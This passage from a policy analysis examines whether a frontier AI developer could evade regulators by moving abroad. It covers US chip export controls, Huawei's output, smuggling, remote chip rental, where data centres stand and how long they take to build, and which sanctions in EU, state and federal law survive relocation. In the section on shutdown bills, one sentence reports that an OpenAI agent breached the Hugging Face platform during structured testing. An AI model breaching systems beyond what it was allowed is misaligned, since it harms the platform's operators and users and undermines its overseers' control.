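Governments at the start of this chain would struggle to punish just one developer. If the Dutch government stopped ASML from supplying TSMC, every developer would eventually run short of chips. But a cloud company can close one customer's account. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, OpenAI gets its computing power mainly from the American companies Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic gets its from Google and Amazon, which are also American.

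### How American law reaches a chip made in Taiwan

Export laws normally cover goods that leave a country's own territory. The American foreign direct product rule also covers some goods that have never been in the United States. It applies when a foreign-made product, or essential equipment in the factory that made it, is the direct result of certain American technology or software. The product must also be going to a buyer or country that the rule covers.

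Nvidia's H100, a chip released in 2022, is one example. Nvidia designed it in the United States, but TSMC makes it in Taiwan and adds South Korean memory. TSMC's factories rely on American manufacturing tools, so the chip meets the first condition. If a Taiwanese company sells it to a buyer in Shanghai, the sale also meets the second condition, and the seller needs a licence from the US government. The seller would need that licence even if a British company had designed the chip.

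The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, first restricted advanced AI chips in October 2022. It revised those restrictions a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023).

Exporting an H100 to Canada generally does not require a licence, so a developer that moved there could at first keep buying the chips. The US Commerce Department could stop this by adding the developer to its Entity List of companies that need a licence to receive American goods. It listed the Chinese company Huawei in 2019, and the next year it extended the foreign direct product rule to chips that foreign factories made for Huawei. TSMC then stopped supplying Huawei.

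The licence requirement would apply to a developer that moved to China even if the developer were not specifically listed. Guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) confirms that the requirement covers companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in China and certain other countries.

### How long a developer could carry on

An American cloud company could cut off a relocated developer at once, but a developer that already owned chips abroad could keep using them. Epoch AI's overview of AI chips found that the median time between a leading chip's release and the last frontier model trained on it was 3.9 years, ranging from 2.3 to 4.5 years across designs. Chips remain useful for other work after that.

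The developer would fall behind sooner than those figures suggest, because its competitors would keep buying chips. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. Suppose a developer has as much computing power as its main rival when its supply stops, and the rival's total then grows at that rate. Even if none of the developer's chips fail, it would have 40 per cent as much computing power as its rival after one year, 16 per cent after two and about 6 per cent after three. Better algorithms would help the developer get more from the same chips, but the rival would be improving its algorithms too.

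Losing chip supplies is therefore a strong deterrent for a developer that wants to stay at the frontier, but a much weaker way to stop dangerous conduct. The developer would still have its existing models and enough computing power to train others on a similar scale. If a regulator considered those models unsafe, making the company less competitive over three years would not solve the problem.

### Could Huawei replace Nvidia?

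Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, is the obvious alternative supplier to Nvidia. Epoch AI compares the two companies' output in "H100-equivalents", the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same processing power.

| Estimate for 2026 | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| Chips produced | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| H100-equivalents | 880,000 | 23 million |

Huawei therefore produces less than 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia, or at most 6 per cent given the uncertainty in the estimates. Its best chip, the Ascend 950, has about half the processing power of an H100. The comparison probably overstates Huawei's performance, because Nvidia's more mature software lets customers use more of a chip's theoretical capacity. Huawei partly compensates by connecting more chips into a single system, 384 in one design compared with 72 in Nvidia's.

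The Institute for Progress, a think tank cited by Feith in a Hudson Institute publication, gives a lower estimate. It expects Huawei to produce 1 to 2 per cent as much advanced AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026.

Memory is the main obstacle to Huawei's chip production. Its leading chip of 2025 used memory from Samsung and SK Hynix and processors TSMC had made, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its stockpile of foreign parts in 2026. With only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Huawei's output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's until 2028. After that, the bigger problem is chip performance, where Epoch AI expects Huawei to remain three to four years behind Nvidia until at least 2030.

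Developers can still train large models on Chinese hardware. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, claims to have trained one with a trillion parameters on 50,000 domestic chips, though Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* questions whether this is technically plausible. If those chips were as powerful as the average Huawei chip of 2026, together they would match about 29,000 H100s, far fewer than the largest American data centres contain.

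A relocated developer would also have to compete with Chinese AI companies for Huawei's limited supply of chips. Beijing might give it priority for political reasons, but the developer would then depend on the Chinese government instead of the American one.

### Smuggled chips

Smugglers get some chips past the American controls. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that they had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total computing power. The 90 per cent confidence interval is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

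Epoch AI reached this figure by combining two estimates. The first starts from the almost 300,000 H100-equivalents allegedly diverted, according to indictments and news investigations, and adjusts for false allegations and undetected cases. The second starts from the number of sellers in China and how much each sells. The results were about 530,000 and 700,000. Their rough agreement is somewhat reassuring, although both depend heavily on guesses about how much smuggling goes undetected.

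Earlier estimates were lower but overlap with Epoch AI's. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, put the number at 140,000 chips for 2024 alone, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. An analyst at ChinaTalk, a publication about Chinese technology, estimated a total of 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025.

These quantities are large enough to matter to a frontier developer. Epoch AI notes that 660,000 H100-equivalents is comparable to what xAI, a leading American developer, had at the end of 2025. But the smuggled chips went to many buyers over two years, and a developer's needs grow quickly.

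| Quantity | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Huawei's data centre at Horinger, Inner Mongolia | 81,000 |
| All chips smuggled into China through 2025 | 660,000 |
| Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre | About 1.2 million |
| Google's AI chips that Broadcom shipped in the third quarter of 2026 | 2 million |

The first figure comes from Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). The Colossus 2 figure is inferred from Epoch AI's finding that Horinger has 7 per cent of Colossus 2's capacity.

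Suppose a relocated developer owned all 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. To have 2.5 times as many a year later, it would need another 990,000, about twice the 480,000 that Epoch AI estimates smugglers brought into China in 2025. Smuggling on the present scale could therefore keep a developer in business, and might let it train models that would have been near the frontier a year or two earlier, but it could not keep the developer at the frontier for long.

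A well-known company would also find it harder to rely on smuggled chips than hundreds of small buyers would, because American officials would be watching it, and so would any supplier that wanted to keep doing business with the United States.

### Renting chips in another country

Chinese developers have had a legal alternative to smuggling. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) found that Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, which they used over the internet. Tom's Hardware's *China's top AI firms shift model training overseas to access Nvidia GPUs* explains that this was legal if a compliant company outside China owned and managed the hardware. Epoch AI's smuggling estimates do not include these chips.

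This evidence is more relevant to relocation than the evidence on smuggling. Both companies kept their headquarters in China and moved only their training abroad, which gave them access to chips that Nvidia could not sell them in China.

A bill to extend export controls to remote access would let officials close this gap. The House passed it 369 to 22 (Crowell & Moring, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, 2026), but it was still moving through Congress at the end of July (Freshfields, *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?*, 2026).

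On 16 November 2026, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule that restricts remote access to advanced chips by controlling their export. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) explains that a company now needs a licence to send these chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the centre will give certain foreign companies access to more computing power than about 750 H100s provide. The limit applies to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau, China, Russia, Iran or 19 other countries. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence or may lose future supplies.

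The June order against Anthropic was legally doubtful because it is unclear whether using a computer over the internet is an export. BIS partly avoids that question by regulating the shipment of chips. The rule does not cover an American developer that moves to Canada, but officials could use it as a model for such a case by making a data centre's chip supply depend on refusing that developer as a customer.

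Another part of the rule already penalises some moves. Companies need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the chips are for a company with American headquarters that meets reporting requirements. A developer that moved its headquarters from San Francisco to Singapore would lose that exception.

It is too early to know how well the rule works. Associated Press' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) links the rule's timing to scrutiny of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that provides computing power to Chinese customers and is suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Megaspeed says it complies with export law. Nvidia had already set a limit far looser than 750 chips. It told data centres that at least 51 per cent of their business must come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's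 *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*.

### Knowing where the chips are

Officials can't enforce these rules well if they don't know where the chips went after the sale. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in May 2025, would make the Commerce Department require a way to check whether exported chips have reached an unauthorised destination. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that a House committee passed in March, which gives Commerce up to a year to impose the requirement and allows several methods, including periodic inspections. Rehman, who has no legal background, objects that inspections should be unannounced.

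Chips could also report their position when they connect to a network. The American semiconductor industry's trade association called the bill's requirements untested and potentially unfeasible. But Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia representatives told him privately that the company could meet the requirements. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) reports that Nvidia put nothing in writing and has not confirmed his account.

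By early December 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence bill, but it was not yet law. They also included the AI Overwatch Act and the Match Act, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) explains that the AI Overwatch Act would give Congress more oversight of chip exports, and the Match Act would press American allies to stop selling chipmaking equipment to China.

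Location checks would help against smugglers but do little about a relocated frontier developer, whose data centres would be hard to hide anyway. The government would know where the chips were but could not turn them off. Foster plans a stricter bill that would require advanced chips to verify a licence before connecting. In 2024, Sastry and colleagues listed remote enforcement through hardware as an option, but warned that controls on computing power could concentrate power. With a licence check in the chips, a cut-off could take effect when the licence expired instead of over several years. It would also let one government disable computers in hospitals and companies worldwide, which would give foreign buyers a strong reason to look for other chips.

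### A power that few governments have

The United States can use chip supply against a developer almost anywhere. The Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea each control an essential step in chip production, but their companies depend on American technology or customers, and these countries would struggle to act alone against a developer that the US government wanted to protect. US state and European AI regulators have no comparable power.

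American policy on chip sales has also changed repeatedly, often as part of wider negotiations with China. In April 2025, the government restricted sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market, then lifted the restriction in July. In November, after a trade truce with Beijing, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025) paused for one year a rule that extended controls to affiliates of listed companies. In January 2026, the bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allowed officials to consider sales of the more powerful H200 to China case by case, instead of presuming they would refuse.

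The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculated that three million H200s sold to China in 2026 would give the country more AI computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028. Nvidia had stopped selling the H200 there by late 2026. On the day of the November rule, President Trump still defended selling less advanced chips, according to CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access*.

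A developer that moved in the hope that a future trade deal would restore its chip supply would be taking a large risk, because a single year without new chips could leave it with less than half its main rival's computing power. Foreign regulators could cut off a developer's chips only with help from the government that has threatened to restrict their own countries' supply.

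## Where data centres stand and how fast they can move

A developer that kept its chip supply after leaving a country would still need a building for the chips and enough electricity to run them. Few countries have much of either to spare, and a large new site takes years to build. Answering customers' requests is much easier to move than training models.

### Who has the computing power

Epoch AI estimates from customs records and production data that 72 per cent of the world's new AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, including the chips China makes itself. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) counted known supercomputers instead and found similar shares of 75 and 15 per cent.

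Four of the five largest sites that Epoch AI tracks are American. The power figures below cover the computing hardware but not the cooling.

| Site | Owner | Power (MW) | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon, for Anthropic | 1,037 | 818,000 |
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI, formerly xAI | 946 | 1,112,000 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle, for OpenAI | 824 | 1,019,000 |
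| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 |
| Nusajaya, Malaysia | DayOne | 473 | Not listed |

University of Oxford researchers found 132 cloud regions (clusters of large data centres) with AI chips that customers can rent, according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*. The regions were in 33 countries, only 24 of which had chips suited to training. The EU had 27 regions and the United States 26, but these counts don't measure computing power, because the method records which chips a region offers and not how many, as OECD's *The geography of AI compute* explains. *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment paper by Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), compares capacity and finds that all the major AI data centres publicly reported in Europe seem to have less computing power combined than the New Carlisle site alone.

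Figures for individual developers are rougher. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, Anthropic probably more than 1 million, and xAI 600,000 to 700,000. Google and Meta own more than OpenAI rents, but they also use their chips for things like advertising, and Google rents many of its own to other companies.

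These estimates suggest that OpenAI would find it hard to leave the United States without building new data centres. About 16 million H100-equivalents were probably running worldwide at the end of 2025. If the national shares above apply to them, about 2.9 million were outside both the United States and China. OpenAI would have needed almost 60 per cent of those to replace its existing computing capacity, and other customers were already using many of them.

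American companies also operate many of those foreign data centres. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) covers 775 existing and planned projects outside the United States. American companies operated 18 per cent of them, but these accounted for 48 per cent of the total investment. Among projects intended for AI, the American share of investment was 56 per cent. A developer that rented space in an American-operated data centre abroad would therefore remain within reach of American enforcement.

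The datasets have large gaps. Epoch AI estimates in *Largest AI Data Center* that the sites it tracks held only 26 per cent of the world's AI computing power in March 2026, though it has probably found most of the biggest. Federal Reserve staff (2026) treat the Chinese figures as a lower bound, because little about China's computing infrastructure is public. Richardson and colleagues could not identify the operator of 53 per cent of their projects, and they stopped collecting data in 2024. None of these sources shows how much of OpenAI's or Anthropic's work takes place in each country, so a regulator would have to ask the developers or their cloud companies.

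### One campus in Texas

OpenAI's campus at Abilene was built quickly. Crusoe started building it in June 2024, and the first 147 megawatts came on thirteen months later, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. By December 2025 the site was running about 100,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips on more than 200 megawatts. In November 2026, 29 months after work started, it reached 824 megawatts, slightly more than San Diego's average electricity use.

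The Financial Times reported in 2025 that Oracle would spend about $40 billion on some 400,000 chips for the campus, and Crusoe and its partners raised about $15 billion for the buildings and power equipment. On those figures, about a quarter of the cost is for buildings and power equipment that nobody can ship. The chips could in principle go elsewhere, but they belong to Oracle, so OpenAI can't take them. Data centres also replace chips every three to six years, so chips left idle for two years while a new building went up would lose between a third and two-thirds of their working life.

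Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled the finances of a 100-megawatt data centre in ten countries. In their model, a year's delay in opening a US site costs the owner about $550 million over the site's life, which scales to about $4.5 billion for an 824-megawatt site. A company planning another data centre the size of Abilene would therefore accept a rule that cost it $3 billion rather than lose a year by building in a country without the rule. The researchers say the model depends on many debatable assumptions, but the estimated loss is so large that most paperwork and testing duties would cost far less.

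Closing a running site would be much more expensive. In the model, 100 megawatts of recent Nvidia chips bring in nearly $200 million a month, so Abilene's capacity would bring in roughly $1.6 billion a month. To keep that revenue, a developer that meant to leave would build the replacement first, and officials would have a year or more to notice. Epoch AI finds large sites from satellite pictures and building permits, and a government could do the same.

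### Waiting for electricity

The time from approving a project to running the first chips varies widely between countries. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate it at about 22 months in the United Arab Emirates, 24 in the United States, 34 in Britain, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. These rough medians exclude the early search for land and permits.

Most of the difference comes from the wait for power. A gigawatt campus uses as much electricity as a typical nuclear plant produces, and most grids have far less than that to spare. Large transformers take more than two years to arrive in North America, and some take five. Officials in the Emirates can tell state-owned utilities to put AI projects first, while a British or German developer has to wait in a queue.

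Companies can avoid some of the queue for a grid connection by generating power on site, usually from gas. This can save a year or more, and the Abilene data centre used gas turbines for part of its first phase. But large turbines now take two to three years to deliver, and GE Vernova, one of the main manufacturers, has sold out through 2028.

Power contracts also make it expensive to leave a site. In Ohio, the utility AEP makes new large data centres pay for at least 85 per cent of the power they reserve, even if they use less, for up to 12 years. A company that left early would still have to make these payments.

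A country that hopes to attract developers with light rules therefore also needs spare electricity. Tax breaks are a poor substitute. In the Carnegie model, a one-year delay costs an American site more than either losing typical state tax incentives ($338 million) or paying double for electricity ($441 million).

### Training and serving

These obstacles apply mainly to training. When a developer trains a frontier model, tens of thousands of chips work on one calculation and constantly exchange results, so they need very fast connections and are usually close together. Once the model is trained, a small group of chips can answer each customer's request without contacting the rest, so the developer can put copies of the model in a dozen countries and send each customer to whichever has spare capacity.

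A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, fills 2 terabytes and would take about half an hour to copy over a connection of 10 gigabits per second. Setting up the service takes longer, but only days or weeks rather than years if suitable chips are already running at the other end. Older chips are often good enough for serving a model, which is why nine of the 33 countries in the Oxford count can serve models but not train large ones.

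Finding available chips is the hard part. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent the whole of Colossus 1, an xAI data centre with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2. Epoch AI reports a price of up to $15 billion a year, possibly well above the usual rate. Rental prices for AI chips had risen about 30 per cent that year. Anthropic avoided waiting for construction only because a competitor was willing to give up the computing power, and the chips stayed in Tennessee.

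Shutting down a data centre may not stop the service, because customers in Milan can use a model running in Virginia and barely notice the added fraction of a second. Officials would have to act against its sale instead.

### China's ban on Bitcoin mining

Governments have rarely forced a whole computing industry to move, but China did so with Bitcoin miners, who use specialised machines to compete for new coins by solving numerical puzzles. On 21 May 2021, a committee of the State Council announced a crackdown on mining, and over the following weeks provinces ordered miners to shut down.

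The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimates each country's share of mining from the internet addresses of miners in several large mining pools.

| Share of world mining (%) | April 2021 | August 2021 | January 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 46 | 0 | 21 |
| United States | 17 | 35 | 38 |
| Kazakhstan | 8 | 18 | 13 |
| Russia | 7 | 11 | 5 |

Most of China's Bitcoin-mining machines had probably not reached America or Kazakhstan by August, even though those countries' shares of the network's computing power had risen. If China's 46 per cent had disappeared, America's share would have risen from 17 to 31 per cent and Kazakhstan's from 8 to 15 per cent without any machines moving. The network's total computing power is a better guide to the pace of the move. It fell by about half between May and early July and did not return to its old level until December, by which time miners had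 found new sites and bought new machines.

Some companies were much quicker. Bit Mining, a Chinese firm listed in New York, had its first 320 machines in Kazakhstan a month after the announcement. But Kazakhstan soon ran short of electricity, and in January 2022 its grid operator cut off the miners, including those who had moved there only months earlier to escape a ban elsewhere.

China's recorded share also jumped from zero to 22 per cent in September 2021, more than anyone could have rebuilt in a month. The Cambridge researchers thought it likely that many miners had carried on in secret, using foreign internet addresses, and later stopped hiding. The zero in the table is therefore too low, and some of the foreign shares for August are probably too high. Mining in China has continued since, and in October 2025 the data company Hashrate Index put the country's share at about 14 per cent.

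The ban drove much of the industry abroad in about half a year but failed to eliminate the rest. An AI cluster would take longer to move. A mining machine weighs around 15 kilograms, uses about as much power as a kettle and needs only an ordinary internet connection. Each machine can start earning as soon as it is plugged in, without waiting for the others. One rack of Nvidia's GB200 chips weighs well over a tonne, draws about 120 kilowatts and needs liquid cooling, and a large training run needs hundreds of these racks wired together. A frontier cluster would also be harder to keep running in secret, because small mining operations can scatter among warehouses and hydroelectric dams, while a campus of several hundred megawatts is visible in satellite images.

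### Campuses in the Gulf

In May 2025, the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced a campus in Abu Dhabi that could eventually use 5 gigawatts. OpenAI's part, Stargate UAE, is a planned 1-gigawatt site. The Emirati company G42 is building it, and OpenAI and Oracle plan to operate it.

The American government attached conditions. American companies would run the data centres, and the Emirates promised to finance at least as much capacity in the United States as it got at home. *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia* (Soliman, 2026) reports that in November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 and HUMAIN, a Saudi company, to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. Both had to meet security and reporting requirements. The 35,000 chips are less than a tenth of the number planned for Abilene, so Washington could see how the companies behaved before it approved more.

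The war between the United States and Iran has made the Gulf less attractive. Iran's military publicly threatened Stargate UAE. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite one estimate that the cost of insuring $100 million of property in the Gulf against war rose nineteenfold to $5 million. In their model of ten countries, the UAE ranks first without the war, but would fall to sixth if the war delayed construction by a year, raised building costs by 20 per cent and kept insurance expensive.

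A Biden administration rule issued in January 2025 would have directly limited data centre campuses abroad. It would have capped the number of advanced chips that most countries, including Switzerland and Saudi Arabia, could import, according to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025). Large American cloud companies could have built in those countries without their chips counting towards the caps if they kept at least half their AI computing power in the United States and put no more than 7 per cent in any one capped country. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule.

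Since then, the government has handled large foreign sites through individual deals and chip licences. This gives officials more freedom to bargain over each site. But they could approve a dozen projects, each harmless by itself, that together put most of a company's new capacity abroad, which the old rule would have prevented.

### OpenAI's British project

OpenAI announced a British version of Stargate in September 2025, with up to 8,000 Nvidia chips at first and perhaps 31,000 later. It shelved the plan in April 2026. Shehadi, in *UK seeks AI sovereignty while US tech companies expand in London*, attributes this to high energy costs and uncertainty over copyright law. OpenAI had raised both issues with the British government a year earlier.

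The decision supports the view that new investment is easier to redirect than existing operations, since OpenAI did not have to close anything. The role of copyright is less clear. British law on training would affect a data centre that trained models, but the site could have served British customers without training anything. Energy was a problem whether or not it trained models, and the typical British project takes ten months longer than an American one. OpenAI also had a reason to mention copyright, because the government was still deciding what to do about it.

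Meanwhile, OpenAI was planning to double its London staff of 200, and Anthropic was planning to open offices there for 800 people. Britain would gain researchers while losing a data centre that its officials could have inspected. But even with 31,000 chips, the project would have been less than a tenth the size of Abilene, so a British order to switch it off would only have inconvenienced OpenAI.

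### Data centres in orbit

Some companies want to put AI chips on satellites, where sunlight is almost constant and they don't have to wait for a grid connection. Google has planned to launch two prototype satellites by early 2027, and in January 2026 SpaceX asked American regulators for permission to launch up to a million satellites for computing. The hardware in orbit so far has been tiny. In November 2025, the American start-up Starcloud launched a satellite carrying one Nvidia H100 and used it to run a small language model. Colossus 2 alone has the computing power of 1.1 million H100s, so a developer could not move frontier training to space at anything like its present scale.

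Data centres in orbit would also be subject to national law. Under the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, a country keeps jurisdiction over the satellites on its register and has to authorise and supervise what its companies do in space. An American developer would need American permission to launch and to use radio frequencies. It could try to register its satellites in a more lenient country, as shipowners do with ships, but it would still need a rocket, and SpaceX, an American company, launches most of the world's satellites.

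### Would foreign sites make it easier to leave later?

A foreign campus could make it easier for a developer to move abroad, even if the company built it only for the electricity. A training run needs one big site, not a majority of the company's chips. Stargate UAE's planned 1 gigawatt would be less than a tenth of the more than 10 gigawatts OpenAI expects to have in 2027, but it would roughly match New Carlisle, the largest data centre today by power. If Stargate UAE reaches that size, OpenAI could train a very advanced model there, though the biggest American sites should be about twice as large by 2028.

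OpenAI might not escape American authority by using the site, because an American company would still operate it and the American government could block replacement chips. A site with a foreign operator would offer more independence. DayOne, the Singapore-based owner of the Nusajaya campus, already has the largest AI data centre that Epoch AI tracks outside the United States, though American officials could still restrict its chip supply.

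Much of the computing that a weaker regulator, such as California, might want to control is already outside its territory. The largest known campuses that OpenAI and Anthropic use are in Texas and Indiana, and California is not among the five states where Epoch AI has found the most large sites. The companies chose these locations for power and land, not to avoid California's laws. Still, if California ordered OpenAI to stop a training run in Abilene, Texas, it could take the company and its executives to court but could not send anyone to switch off the machines.

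A developer that moves abroad also gives its new host government leverage over it. Phillips-Robins and colleagues point out that a government can more easily inspect, tax and bargain with a company that has sunk money into its territory than with one that serves it from abroad. Once OpenAI depends on a gigawatt of data centre capacity in Abu Dhabi, the Emirati government can make demands too, and it controls the electricity.

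## Which sanctions survive a move

Moving abroad can only weaken sanctions that a regulator already has. The AI laws now in force include fewer severe sanctions than Ayres and Braithwaite's enforcement pyramid, and the American state laws lack the most severe kind, an order to shut down.

### The EU's sanctions

Enforcement of the EU AI Act starts with persuasion. The AI Office can open a "structured dialogue" with a developer of general-purpose models. If the developer of a model with systemic risk offers to reduce that risk, the Commission can make the promise legally binding. Officials can also demand documents and access to the model for testing.

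According to the European Commission's *Article 93* page, the Commission can then request that a developer meet its obligations, reduce a serious risk that testing has revealed, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that refuses risks a fine. The Commission's *Article 101* page lists the maximum as 3 per cent of the previous year's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum therefore exceeds €15 million once turnover passes €500 million.

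Refusing to withdraw a dangerous model carries the same maximum fine as withholding a document, though the Commission must consider how serious the violation was and how long it lasted. Article 101 also mentions periodic penalty payments, which could add up for as long as a developer refused to comply, but it sets no rate for them.

Officials have stronger powers over products built on the models. When one company makes both the model and the product, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, Article 75 gives the AI Office the powers of a market surveillance authority, which include ordering a product off the market.

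Article 93 has applied only since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 93*. Before fining a developer, the Commission must also send it preliminary findings and hear its reply. No such fine seems to have become public by early December.

### The states' sanctions

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025), a large developer that breaks these rules or its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. A developer with annual revenue of $50 billion earns that much in less than 11 minutes.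 An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly.

The state will do little to name and shame developers either. From January 2027, its annual report on safety incidents will contain only anonymised and combined information, according to the law firm ZwillGen.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours and carries penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois' SB 315 adds mandatory third-party evaluation, which California and New York both dropped from their bills, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS.

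None of the three laws lets officials stop a model. California's earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut their models down, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. CSIS found no such requirement in the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York.

In September 2026, Governor Newsom ordered a working group to suggest ways to strengthen California's AI safety laws. Anthropic replied in a letter dated 15 October, proposing that independent evaluators report risks to the attorney general, who could ask a court to pause a model that might soon cause a catastrophe (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block risky AI models*). The court could stop the model's release, its use inside the company or further work on it. In recommendations sent five days later, OpenAI supported shutdown controls and auditors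 working inside companies, but not court orders to block models.

### Federal powers

Congress has not passed a law on frontier AI, so federal officials rely on powers meant for other purposes. The least coercive option is a voluntary scheme, set up by an executive order of 2 June 2026, in which developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. The order expressly rules out compulsory licensing, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

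If a developer won't cooperate, the government can stop buying its products. There are few options between that and using export controls or IEEPA, both of which carry up to 20 years in prison for wilful violations. Officials used export controls in June to take Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline. According to the Hungarian outlet Mandiner, Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, thought it embarrassing that the Commerce Department had to resort to an export law.

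| Level | EU | California | US federal government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Structured dialogue, binding commitments | Published safety frameworks | Voluntary testing |
| Information | Documents and access to the model | Incident reports within 15 days or 24 hours | No general duty to report |
| Financial penalty | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | Loss of government contracts |
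| Stopping a model | Request to withdraw it, backed by a fine | None | Export licence requirement |
| Prison | None in the Act | None in SB 53 | Up to 20 years under export and emergency laws |

### Bills with shutdown powers

The most detailed proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July. Its ordinary penalties reach $1 million per violation per day, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office. The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill defines catastrophic risk broadly as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident such as a cyberattack.

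A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, though the secretary could renew a final order after a new finding. Defying an order would cost up to $10 million per violation per day. One violation that continued for 135 days would therefore cost up to $1.35 billion, or about ten days' revenue for the developer earning $50 billion a year. Its executives would probably worry more about the criminal penalty of up to ten years in prison for wilful violations.

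The bill also covers some kinds of relocation. An order would bind the developer's affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly helped it continue. Unless the secretary decided otherwise, the order would also cover modified copies of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs. If the developer assigned the weights to a subsidiary in Bermuda, the order would therefore bind the subsidiary too. But the bill defines a developer as a company operating in interstate or foreign commerce, so a company that had cut every business tie with the United States might argue that it no longer qualified.

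Another clause would stop the president from using any other law to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That could rule out another order like June's, but he might still be able to use export controls to keep a developer in the country for economic reasons.

Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying the order. Two days before Lieu introduced the bill, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had breached the AI platform Hugging Face. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out a possible gap in the bill, which excludes structured testing, where that breach began.

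Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that only the Commerce Department could seek to halt a model, and that it would have to ask a federal judge. Safety advocates objected that this would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and Anthropic promised changes, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

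None of these proposals was law by early December 2026. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act and might proceed without Obernolte. Bills that don't pass by 3 January will lapse, and sponsors will have to reintroduce them in a Congress that Democrats control.

### Six sanctions and four moves

The table shows what happens to each sanction when a developer makes one move and changes nothing else. It is written from the perspective of the government whose territory the developer leaves, on the assumption that this government's law provides for the sanction.

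| Sanction | Moves incorporation | Moves staff | Moves computing hardware | Stops selling there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publicity | Works | Works, but officials may learn less | Works, but inspection is harder | Weaker |
| Fine | Works if officials can reach assets or payments | Works | Works while sales continue | Works only against assets left behind |
| Personal liability | Works | Depends on travel and extradition | Works | Works on executives who remain |
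| Market restriction | Works | Works | Works | Has nothing left to restrict |
| Shutdown order | Works | Works on machines left behind | Works only through people and courts | Works for a home state, not for a host market |
| Supply cut-off (mainly American) | Works | Works | Works at once on rented chips, slowly on owned ones | Works |

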